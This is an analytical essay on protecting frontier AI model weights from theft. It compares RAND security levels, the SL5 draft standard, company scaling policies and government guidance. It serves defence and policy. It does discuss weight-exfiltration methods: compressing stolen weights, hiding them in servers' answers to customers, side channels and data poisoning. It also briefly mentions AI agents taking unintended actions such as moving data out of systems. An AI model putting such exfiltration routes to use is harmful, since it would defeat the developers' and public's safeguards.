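In the lower rows, the attacker still depends on having people or equipment in the right place. An intelligence service can't copy an officer who has spent three years getting a job at a data centre. A company that hires people it has only seen on a screen loses some of this protection, because AI can help an applicant impersonate someone else. Meeting new staff in person restores much of the protection.

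AI therefore gives experts little reason to change a 2024 estimate that a leading state would struggle to get a person or a device into a guarded site. It gives much more reason to reconsider doubts that anyone outside the leading services could collect dozens of zero-days.

If cheap zero-days let attackers break ordinary software layers more often, a company's safety depends more on the barriers that AI barely affects. An air gap may therefore be worth more than it was in 2024, even if it is just as likely to fail. Its value also depends on what happens after malicious code gets through. Code on an isolated network can't receive instructions from an outside operator, which used to be a serious handicap for attackers. An AI agent could decide what to do next by itself, if the attacker managed to smuggle one in and run it on one of the many suitable machines in an AI company's isolated network.

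## Choosing defences when the estimates disagree

Companies have to choose their defences before the experts agree. RAND's rule was to put each measure in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the matching attack vector.

A score of 1 covers chances of success up to 20 percent, so the rule amounts to a 20 percent cut-off. If the experts' combined estimate is 19 percent, the matching security level gets no measure against that attack. At 21 percent it gets one, and the result is the same at 90 percent.

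Side channels score 1 for criminals but 2 for ordinary state operations (OC4), so SL4 is the first level with measures against them. At SL4, machines that hold the weights can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. SL5 adds random noise and delays on outside connections, and computing times that don't depend on the weights. If the OC4 score had been 1, the SL4 measures would have moved up to SL5 under the rule.

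One expert could make that difference. Suppose nine experts out of ten put the chance at 15 percent. The score is 1 if the tenth agrees, but if the tenth says 80 percent, the average rises to 21.5 percent and the score is 2. RAND adjusted its lists after further consultation, so the real process was less mechanical, but a slightly different panel could still have produced a different list.

The cut-off also determines which attack vectors matter only to companies worried about states. RAND's table contains nine:

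- deliberate weaknesses in access control products
- model extraction (working out the weights from a model's answers)
- side channels
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
- planted agents
- leverage over the organisation

RAND counts only eight in its text, perhaps because it leaves out a military takeover, the only one of the nine that scores 1 for OC4. Five of the other eight score 2 for OC4, so a small fall in the estimate could take them off the SL4 list. The other three (planted agents, organisational leverage and getting past physical access controls) score 3 and would come off it only if their estimates fell by at least 20 percentage points.

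The rule leaves out the cost of the measure. Moving a server away from a window may be worthwhile even if an attack has only a 5 percent chance of succeeding, while rebuilding a data centre with shielded walls may not be worthwhile at 25 percent. When an estimate is near the cut-off, a company would do better to compare the cost of the measure with the risk it removes.

### How much extra layers help

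Defenders can use redundant security layers to prepare for attacks that nobody has estimated correctly. RAND wants testers to attack each independent layer separately, and it counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the system's security.

The table shows the chance that an attacker gets through every layer. The last two columns add a 10 percent chance of a single cause that defeats all the layers, such as a corrupt administrator.

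| Layers | Each falls 20% of the time | Each falls 80% of the time | 20%, plus a shared cause | 80%, plus a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 4% | 64% | 13.6% | 67.6% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.16% | 41% | 10.1% | 46.9% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0003% | 17% | 10.0% | 25.1% |

If two experts put the chance at 20 and 80 percent for each layer, their estimates differ by a factor of four for one layer and, if the layers really are independent, by a factor of roughly 65,000 for eight. This may be one reason why experts who seem fairly close on individual defences disagree so much about SL5.

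Extra layers can't lower the 10 percent chance that a shared cause defeats them all, so someone who thinks the layers are strong should stop adding them early and look for shared causes. With four strong layers, halving the chance of a shared cause cuts the total risk from 10.1 to 5.2 percent, while adding four more layers barely changes it. Someone who thinks the layers are weak gains more from adding four, which cuts the risk from 46.9 to 25.1 percent.

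Testing each layer of defence separately can show how strong that layer is, but can easily miss a weakness that all the layers share. A company should also ask its testers how many layers one person, one supplier or one stolen key could disable.

Buying from different suppliers removes some shared causes of failure. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between sites, so a flaw in one product leaves the other working. But their draft includes a warning from NIST, the US standards body, that more variety makes a system more complex and can lead to mistakes. A company that buys eight unfamiliar products could easily misconfigure one.

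### Three ways to decide

In this invented example, a company can buy basic, middle or strong defences and has to choose while the experts still disagree. Costs and losses are in the same arbitrary units, and the chances of theft depend on which view of state attackers is right.

| Build | Cost | Theft if states are ordinary | Theft if only extreme measures work | Theft if nothing works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
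| Basic | 1 | 5% | 80% | 98% |
| Middle | 5 | 2% | 40% | 95% |
| Strong | 25 | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The expected cost of a build is its price plus the chance of theft multiplied by the loss. If the loss is 100, the middle build's expected cost is 7 if state hackers are ordinary, 45 if only extreme measures stop them, and 100 if nothing does.

A company that gives the three views equal weight can choose the build with the lowest average cost. A cautious company might instead compare what each build costs under that build's least favourable view, and choose the lowest. It could also try to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is the difference between a build's cost and that of the cheapest build under the same view. The middle build's regrets are 1, 10 and 1, so its greatest is 10.

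| Build | Average, loss of 100 | Worst case, loss of 100 | Greatest regret, loss of 100 | Average, loss of 1,000 | Worst case, loss of 1,000 | Greatest regret, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62 | 99 | 46 | 611 | 981 | 676 |
| Middle | 51 | 100 | 10 | 462 | 955 | 280 |
| Strong | 59 | 115 | 20 | 362 | 925 | 10 |

With a loss of 100, the middle build has the lowest average cost and the smallest maximum regret. Planning only for the worst case favours the basic build, which provides the least security. The worst case is always that nothing works against the attacker, and under that view extra protection removes too little risk to justify its cost.

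With a loss of 1,000, the strong build is best by all three rules. Even if no defence works well, cutting the chance of theft from 95 to 90 percent is worth 50 units, and the strong build costs only 20 more than the middle one.

All of the rules require judgment. The average depends on how much weight the company gives each view. Regret doesn't use weights, but it depends on which views and builds the company includes, so adding a far-fetched view can change the answer.

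### When the model's value matters more than the dispute

In this example, the choice depends more on the size of the loss than on which view of state hackers is right. Someone who is 90 percent sure that state hackers are ordinary, and who divides the other 10 percent equally between the remaining views, would minimise average cost by choosing the middle build if the loss is 100 and the strong build if it is 1,000. So would someone who is 90 percent sure that no defence works. Only someone confident that extreme measures are both necessary and sufficient would prefer the strong build in both cases.

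If the views are given equal weight, the strong build becomes a better choice than the middle one once the loss exceeds about 167. If the loss is 1,000, learning for certain which view is right before building would save only about 3 units on average. If the company mistook a loss of 1,000 for one of 100, it would choose the middle build, which would cost 100 units more on average than the strong one.

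That result depends on the prices. If the strong build cost 200, resolving the dispute would be worth about 35 units, and more research might be a good investment. The comparison is still worth making before a company spends years trying to find out what foreign services can do.

The loss also depends on who bears it. A theft might cost a company 100 and the public 1,000, so the company and its government could want different builds even if they agree about the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave organisations to decide which algorithmic insights to protect by weighing each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. For model weights, RAND also considers whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. The loss from a theft falls as rivals catch up, so a company may need its strongest protection only for its newest models.

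### Measures that most views support

Some measures are worth having under almost any view, including the basic infrastructure that RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported. This infrastructure stops criminals and gives the security team the control it needs to add other measures and respond to an intrusion. One such measure is keeping track of copies of sensitive data. An attack through an extra, less secure copy scores 5 for both OC4 and OC5, so heavily securing the main copy does little good if a researcher has left another on an ordinary server.

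Narrow interfaces to the weights are similarly useful. For researchers who adjust a model, RAND suggests software that lets them run data through the model without seeing its weights. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight can reveal the whole model if someone runs it often enough. A narrow interface helps against dishonest employees and intruders who have taken over an employee's account. It also gives the security team fewer actions to monitor.

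Confidential computing, the other point of overwhelming agreement, should keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. For this to work, RAND says the secure hardware must resist physical attack, create and keep its own encryption key, and run only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Products still fell short of these requirements in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of these protections, and that commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks. They also worry that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out. A company should therefore buy the technology for the protection it already gives, but not treat it as a complete barrier against a state.

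The case for other measures depends much more on the estimates. Radio shielding, hardware from a short list of trusted suppliers and going from four layers to eight are all expensive, and they add little if the only threats are criminals and ordinary state operations. Some disputed measures are cheap enough to try anyway. RAND put honeypots on the SL3 list although many experts believed them ineffective. A honeypot can be as simple as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it.

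If a defence takes years to build, a company has to start construction before the evidence is complete. In most other cases, it can follow RAND's general advice to get one security level working well before paying for the next.

### Limits on outgoing data

Hardware can limit how much data leaves a building, and therefore how much a thief outside can receive. For example, a cable can have a maximum speed that a flaw in the software on either side can't raise. Thiergart and colleagues use such a limit as a last barrier, meant to hold even if nobody notices the theft.

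RAND proposes different limits on outgoing data at different security levels. At SL3, researchers who can run any code on the weights should be limited to extracting less than about 1 percent of the model's size a year. At SL4, a hardware limit of perhaps 5 percent a year applies to all continuous connections. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including discs and paper.

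For a 2 TB model, the SL4 limit is 100 GB a year, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. At the SL5 limit of 50 GB a month, it would take 40 months. The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12 TB, but because the levels are cumulative, an SL5 company presumably has to meet both.

The thief may not need all 2 TB. Models often work well with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the size to a quarter. RAND advised companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could compress a model 16 to 100 times because, unlike a company serving customers, they can spend time repairing it afterwards.

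The table shows how this would affect a limit of 50 GB a month. The last column assumes the company has a 0.1 percent chance each day of noticing the theft.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time needed | Chance that the company notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 TB | 40 months | 70% |
| A 4-bit version | 500 GB | 10 months | 26% |
| A version compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 2.5 months | 7% |
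| A version compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 12 days | 1% |

The evidence for the last two rows is uneven. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and retrained much less, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent. The figure for compression of 100 times or more is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers didn't run full tests of that model's abilities. Planners should still assume that compression will improve, and basing a limit on the full file size would be a mistake.

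Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had already broken into a server and was hiding the weights in the server's answers to customers. The time in days is *T* = *Mc* / *ENs*, where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives a day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can hide stolen data.

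The estimate for a model like GPT-4 assumes 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1 percent, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 percent. If each account also receives one image a day, the thief can extract the compressed model in less than four days.

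These numbers are favourable to the thief, who needs 200,000 accounts that nobody finds suspicious. But they show that the products a company offers can matter as much as its security budget. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and audio, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers. Despite their results, they call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

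### What the limits would cost

Opponents complain that limits on outgoing data would harm legitimate work, which is easy to understand for a large public service. Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes. If 100 million people each receive that much in a day, the servers send out 3 TB, more than the size of the 2 TB model. RAND's SL4 limit of 100 GB a year would be enough for only about 9,000 people receiving ten pages a day. RAND said the right threshold needed more research.

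Better text compression would let the same limit serve more users. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model with small add-ons trained for particular topics to compress chatbot text to about 9 percent of its original size without losing a word. That was half the size they achieved without the add-ons. Asking the model to rewrite answers more concisely before compressing them reduced some mathematical answers to about 4 percent. If text shrinks to a tenth of its size, the same limit serves 90,000 users instead of 9,000, which is still far too few for a popular chatbot.

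Rinberg and colleagues also propose keeping the strongest model behind a very strict limit and having a weaker model outside write the full reply. The weaker model can ask the strongest one only yes-or-no questions, so each answer uses one bit. In their tests, ten answers let the weaker model solve between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that only stronger models had originally solved.

Those results make the method look better than it is. In the main tests, the strong model had the correct solutions when it answered. Much of the improvement came from making the weaker model check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the weaker model solved 7.9 percent of the problems with the stronger model's answers and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. The stronger model's ten answers therefore added little on the hardest problems, where customers would most want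 its help.

Limits are much easier to accept for internal research. RAND suggests letting approved researchers each take out 1 GB a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 160 years to copy 2 TB, but all 50 together would need 40 months. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing more of the work inside the protected area, so that less has to leave. For example, a model inside could send out a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

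Training across several sites is harder. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between the protected areas that hold weights, and require anything above the limit to travel on encrypted drives. They admit that this may make distributed training infeasible, and their speculative alternative is to exchange updates daily on physical drives. They also say that companies will need other controls if a model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

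The two sides may therefore be arguing about different systems. Supporters have a strong case for an isolated research network with a few dozen users, while opponents have a strong case for a chatbot with 100 million. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data. So a large AI company can operate with some limits, but this doesn't show whether it could operate with limits as strict as RAND's.

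The same paper recommends combining limits with checks on a server's answers, which make it harder to hide stolen data in them. It also suggests a "one in, one out" rule, under which a server could send a message only in reply to a request. This would prevent a hidden program from sending the weights unprompted, but a thief with many accounts could keep making requests.

A limit of this size on network transfers does not protect algorithmic insights, and better text compression would help someone stealing them as much as it helps customers. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is why RAND's SL5 limit covers physical media too.

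### If nothing would keep the attacker out

In the example with a loss of 100, a company certain that no defence works against state hackers should still buy the basic build, as should one certain that state hackers are ordinary attackers. But the pessimistic company expects a theft, so it should spend some of the savings on preparing for it.

Delay can be valuable even if the attacker always succeeds eventually. Suppose the loss from a theft starts at 1,000 and halves every six months as newer models appear. A defence that always fails after a year reduces the loss to 250. Defenders can gain time by limiting outgoing data and by changing keys and accounts often enough to force an intruder to start again.

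Delay also gives the company time to notice a theft. RAND's SL4 list includes logs that nobody can edit and a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to send data out. If the program ever succeeds, the security team has found a gap that a thief could use. If the team spots a theft in progress, it can cut the connection. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. But RAND warns that if a model is built from many specialised parts, a quarter of its weights might be dangerous, so stopping a theft halfway may be too late.

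Deterring theft requires knowing who stole the weights. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in a model's weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after training the model some more. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. Heavy compression would probably change the weights much more than that training did.

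Even a perfect mark helps only someone who can examine the stolen weights. It could help trace a copy that a thief sells or publishes, but a state that keeps its copy secret has no reason to let anyone examine it. The threat of prosecution is likewise more likely to deter an employee who lives in the country than a foreign intelligence officer.

A company can also decide in advance what it will do after a theft. Cutting off the thief's accounts and replacing every exposed key may protect the next model, though it won't recover the stolen weights. The company needs to know who can shut down its connections at night and whom it will tell in government. It should also know what the stolen model can do, so that others can prepare. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, the makers of important software will want to find those flaws first.

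In the example with a loss of 1,000, suppose a response plan costs 3 and reduces the loss by a fifth. With the strong build, the plan saves 180 on average if nothing works and 67 if all three views are equally likely. If states are ordinary, it saves 2 on average, so a defender who buys it loses only 1.

Pessimists should also ask whether to train a dangerous model at all. A company that expects a state to steal its models should treat training one as giving that state a copy. If the company does train the model, it might leave out data that teaches the most dangerous skills, since a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards but can't easily add knowledge the model never had.

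## What standards bodies, companies and governments have decided to build

AI companies and governments have started choosing defences before experts agree. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most ambitious plan. Most company policies and government guidance are less ambitious, and some don't specify which attackers the measures should stop.

### The first draft of an SL5 standard

The task force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that later surveyed national security staff about AI. In May 2025 Thiergart said it had about 40 people. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group predicts that without a special effort, SL5 will probably not exist by the time AI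 can automate AI research.

The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026 and published in May. Thiergart and colleagues took RAND's top-priority operation (OC5) as the attacker and asked what a company would have to build, rather than making their own estimate of what a leading intelligence service can do. This lets the work proceed while experts disagree, but it doesn't establish whether the finished measures would be enough.

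The company decides which models are dangerous enough to need SL5. It must then protect those models, their inputs and outputs, and the research and software that could help a rival build something similar. The draft supplements a NIST catalogue of security controls and lists only what SL5 adds or changes, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new.

The design puts one protected network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, though it can link several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that read the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

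Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment interactively there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined machines on the outer network, where code doesn't need a full human review. This should let much of the research continue at a reasonable speed. The restrictions most hinder researchers who study the inside of a model, because they need the weights and often work by trying many small changes.

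The standard requires links between sites to use encryption devices from two suppliers. This doesn't protect against a mathematical weakness in a cipher that both devices use. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which algorithms their December discoveries affect, so companies can't yet tell whether any pair of devices shares the problem. A later version of the standard could require two different kinds of cipher as well as two suppliers.

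The draft's building requirements draw on the rules for facilities where US intelligence staff handle classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete, soundproofed enclosure, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

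The company must also sort its staff into five sensitivity levels. Applicants fill in a private version of the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the most sensitive posts require interviews with the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

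### Starting with what takes years

Version 0.1 covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. The task force allows six months for switching to SL5, so anything that would take longer has to be ready, or nearly ready, before a company decides to switch.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can hide their memory from the rest of the computer, prove what software they are running and encrypt the data they send to one another. Chip makers have to include these features before they finish the design. If a new chip takes three years from early design to delivery, a company that wants the features in 2029 has to persuade the maker in 2026 to include them, even if it ends up never using them.

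The draft leaves out most everyday controls because companies can add them later, not because they matter less. The plan is to take many of them from an existing US defence standard for classified cloud systems. A company that built everything in version 0.1 and nothing else would still be far short of SL5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about protecting algorithmic insights. They say any company that might need level 3 or higher within the next several years should consider preparing its buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now. At level 5, setting up accredited buildings alone can take years, and a company may need government help to get staff cleared.

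Staff at these levels face severe restrictions. At level 4, employees need approval for some foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They must take holidays so that whoever covers their job might notice anything odd. Guards may search them when they leave. At level 5, nobody can work on the insights from home, travel rules are tighter, and staff may have to live at the site or next to it. People in the most secret compartments can't work in any other compartment, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rules apply even when a critical system is down.

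Thiergart thinks some measures of this kind would fail in practice. She said in 2025 that getting leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert would be extremely hard, because none of them want to go. Secure rooms in city offices, which the SL5 draft allows, are a sensible compromise. But engineers who work in them can still meet outsiders, including foreign recruiters, unsupervised after work. RAND's researchers suggest living quarters on site partly to limit such contact.

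Staff restrictions are also harder to keep in reserve than buildings. A company can build a shielded room in 2027 and leave it half empty until 2029, but it can't easily find out how its researchers would react to strict travel rules until it imposes them. If a fifth resigned, the company might decide not to switch. It could reduce this risk by telling new staff about the possible restrictions before they accept the job, and by trying the rules on a small team first.

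### Questions the draft leaves open

The draft does not settle the experts' disagreement about radio emissions. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding for the buildings and for the racks that hold the protected models. The racks should weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies. But the draft leaves several points undecided, including whether a weaker specification would be enough, which category of emissions protection the buildings need, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

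The specification matters because it determines how close a spy must get to read a signal. A reduction of 100 decibels cuts the signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so the spy would have to get 100,000 times closer to receive the signal at the same strength. A spy who could read an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre of the shielded one. With a reduction of 30 decibels, the distance would be about 32 metres, which is still inside a fence 50 metres from the building.

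Real shielding leaks at doors and cables, and the distance rule does not hold close to the source. But the example suggests that a much weaker specification could be enough against a receiver outside the fence. The full specification makes more sense if the company also expects somebody to smuggle a receiver into the building, or wants a large margin in case attackers have better equipment than its testers do.

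The paper also says that the building rules a company needs depend on the threats it wants to stop. A company that only wants to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys may need fewer rules than one that also wants to protect algorithmic insights and prevent sabotage. That fits the fact that weights are much larger than insights.

In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt it, because a security officer whose employer wants to open a data centre quickly is under pressure to approve it. An outside inspector would help, even one who doesn't work for the government.

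Some of the problems are legal. The task force hasn't settled how to vet people who aren't US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. It is also unsure how much employee monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois, so even a company with a well-secured building might be unable to monitor its staff as closely as the draft intends.

Data coming into the network may be the hardest problem. A company that trains models has to bring in text, code and images from outside, and an attacker can plant material in them that makes a model misbehave. The draft requires companies to hold such data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review what the screening flags. According to the draft, though, the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Companies can't order better detection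 early, as they can a building, because nobody knows how to make it.

### What Anthropic promises

AI companies publish policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the protection it needs. Anthropic's has changed the most, and the changes show how hard it is for a company to promise protection against states.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a grade called ASL-3 for models that could significantly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For these models, Anthropic promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. The October 2024 version specified that ASL-3 security should protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state operations, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

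In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard again. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the standard's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic first applied the standard to a model.

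This small edit to a footnote excluded planted agents and bribed or threatened employees, even though using them is one of the main ways a state would attack. Excluding them was at least honest, because a company that can't yet stop such people does better to say so than to leave customers and officials with the wrong impression.

In the same policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still made the much larger promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level.

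Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that approach. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the industry should do. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, but says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

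It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology develops. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 50 percent chance of stealing each one. The chance that it steals at least one is 87.5 percent. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, the chance falls only to 75 percent, even though that company may have spent heavily and fallen behind.

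The argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, and better security at that one company removes most of the danger. Anthropic could reasonably tie its commitments to how far ahead it is, as well as to what its competitors do.

The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the industry recommendations are what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. He would have expected Anthropic to try very hard to meet at least its own recommendations, and he didn't think the new policy would make that happen.

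Anthropic has some plans aimed at stronger attackers. It has started what it calls moonshot research projects, which look for unusual ways to protect models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. These are sensible investments, but starting research doesn't establish a level of protection, and outsiders can't yet tell which attackers the results would stop.

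For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4, and says they should be safe from theft even by people backed by top-tier states. But RAND designed SL4 to withstand standard state operations, and a model that could do the work of a whole research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for almost exactly the same situation. Anthropic allows for a higher level by saying that the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers.

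It makes an unusual exception for developers and other actors bound by a credible safety agreement that covers the whole industry, who wouldn't have to count as threats to each other's weights. Such an agreement could therefore make a lower level of security sufficient. But governments regularly spy on countries they have agreements with, so a company would need strong evidence of compliance before removing any barriers.

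### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI compare

Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The recommendation rises to SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and to SL4 for those that can fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind says the value of strict security depends partly on other companies adopting it.

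OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls such as layered defences, strict access management and checks on suppliers. The framework doesn't specify which grade of attacker these controls should withstand, so outsiders can't compare it directly with RAND's scale. For Critical models, which include those capable of fully automated AI research, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has defined adequate controls. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

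The differences are clearest for a model that can fully automate AI research:

| Document | Protection against theft | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Thiergart and colleagues | SL5 | Voluntary, and the company chooses which models it covers |
| Anthropic's own plan | At least ASL-3, plus security research and wider logging | The newer security goals are public targets, not hard commitments |
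| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Roughly SL4 | Anthropic won't commit to it alone |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Roughly SL4 | A recommendation that may depend on other companies |
| OpenAI's framework | Not yet defined | Development stops until OpenAI defines it |

None of the three companies promises on its own to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. This doesn't show that they all consider such an attack unlikely, since a company could think it very likely and still refuse to promise a defence that nobody knows how to build without government help.

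### Government plans and guidance

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that data centres running AI on the US government's most sensitive data must resist the "most determined and capable nation-state actors". It calls for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to work with industry to develop technical standards for high-security AI data centres. This is close to the goal of SL5, but it applies to military and intelligence systems, not the companies' main research sites.

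For everyone else, governments have mostly published advice. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cybersecurity agency CISA led the writing of guidelines for developing AI securely, which agencies from many other countries endorsed. In April 2024, the NSA and its partners published guidance on running AI systems, which advised organisations to isolate stored weights, for instance in a separate restricted network or a hardware security module. Britain published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025.

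Following this advice would make companies much harder to steal from. But it doesn't specify what level of attacker the measures should stop or give a number for how well they should work. A company can follow all of it without knowing whether its defenses would stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

In October, the NSA (2026) and partner agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users didn't intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data out of it. Some of the same defences work against spies, since a hacker, like a misbehaving agent, has to get data past the company's barriers. But the guidance is about preparing for accidents during tests and doesn't set a level of protection against foreign states.

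Others want the government to take more responsibility. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that calls for CISA to lead the protection of AI models and data centres. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give companies access to federal services and tools. This could help them with ordinary threats quite soon, but access to those services would not oblige them to reach SL4 or SL5.

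Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat AI labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The strongest reason is that the public bears much of the loss from a theft, which would be true even if we knew exactly what foreign hackers can do.

Data centres also have more to protect than model weights. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a client briefing by a US law firm, says they attract foreign adversaries because they hold concentrations of sensitive data and controlled advanced chips, and because attackers can manipulate their control systems. US agencies have warned that state hackers are already positioning themselves on critical infrastructure networks for future attacks. Even if a data centre has excellent limits on outgoing data, attackers could still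 easily shut it down by interfering with its cooling.

Governments could use incentives as well as rules. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. Power and permits are scarce enough that companies might respond quickly. But the government would need a reliable way to check each company's level, and shouldn't rely on self-certification when the reward is valuable.

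US policy in 2026 still relied largely on cooperation. Tarre (2026), in *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny*, reported concerns that voluntary reviews of advanced models could leave gaps. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three stricter proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None was law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

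The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may keep a dangerous product off the market, but a spy can steal the weights during the weeks or months they exist before release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They might notice poor security early, but a foreign service could try to recruit any evaluator with access to the weights.

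The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. This would give a company a reason to control its own models, but it is less clear that the company would be liable for what a foreign state did with a stolen copy. Powers to evaluate and block models are useful mainly for risks other than theft, unless the regulator also uses them to check how well a company protects its weights during training.

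### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

Governments have previously had to decide which attackers defenders should plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a "design basis threat", a description of the attack that the private guards at a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes a violent assault by well-trained attackers in one or more teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers and some details of their weapons are secret.

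NRC rules don't require a nuclear plant's owner to take special measures against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or someone else. The commission has described the design basis threat as the largest threat that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The government is responsible for anything stronger.

After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increased the threat that nuclear plants had to prepare for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and found it generally logical. Trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do, and the number of attackers that plants had to prepare for was close to what the staff had recommended.

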